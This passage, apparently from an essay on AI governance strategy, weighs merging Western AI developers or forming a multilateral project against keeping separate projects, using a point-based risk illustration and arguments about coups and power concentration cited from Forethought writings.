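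In the 20-point example, suppose racing between Western developers accounts for 4 of the 12 structural points, and merging the developers removes half of those 4. The merger saves 2 points, so it's worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points of risk from a coup or some other seizure of power. If China's response cancels half of the benefit, the limit falls to 1 point.

A project shared by several countries might reduce both dangers. *How to make the future better* suggests one because even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needs people's labour, and several democracies are less likely to all become autocratic. A member of Forethought who is otherwise unconvinced by gradual disempowerment thinks the argument makes a multilateral project more attractive than development by many companies and countries. Someone who mainly fears power grabs may still prefer separate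 projects. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several would spread out much of the danger, and that if one project dominates, the design of the institution governing it will be extremely important. Forethought recommends working on rules that would make either arrangement safer, which people can do without first agreeing on how many projects there should be.
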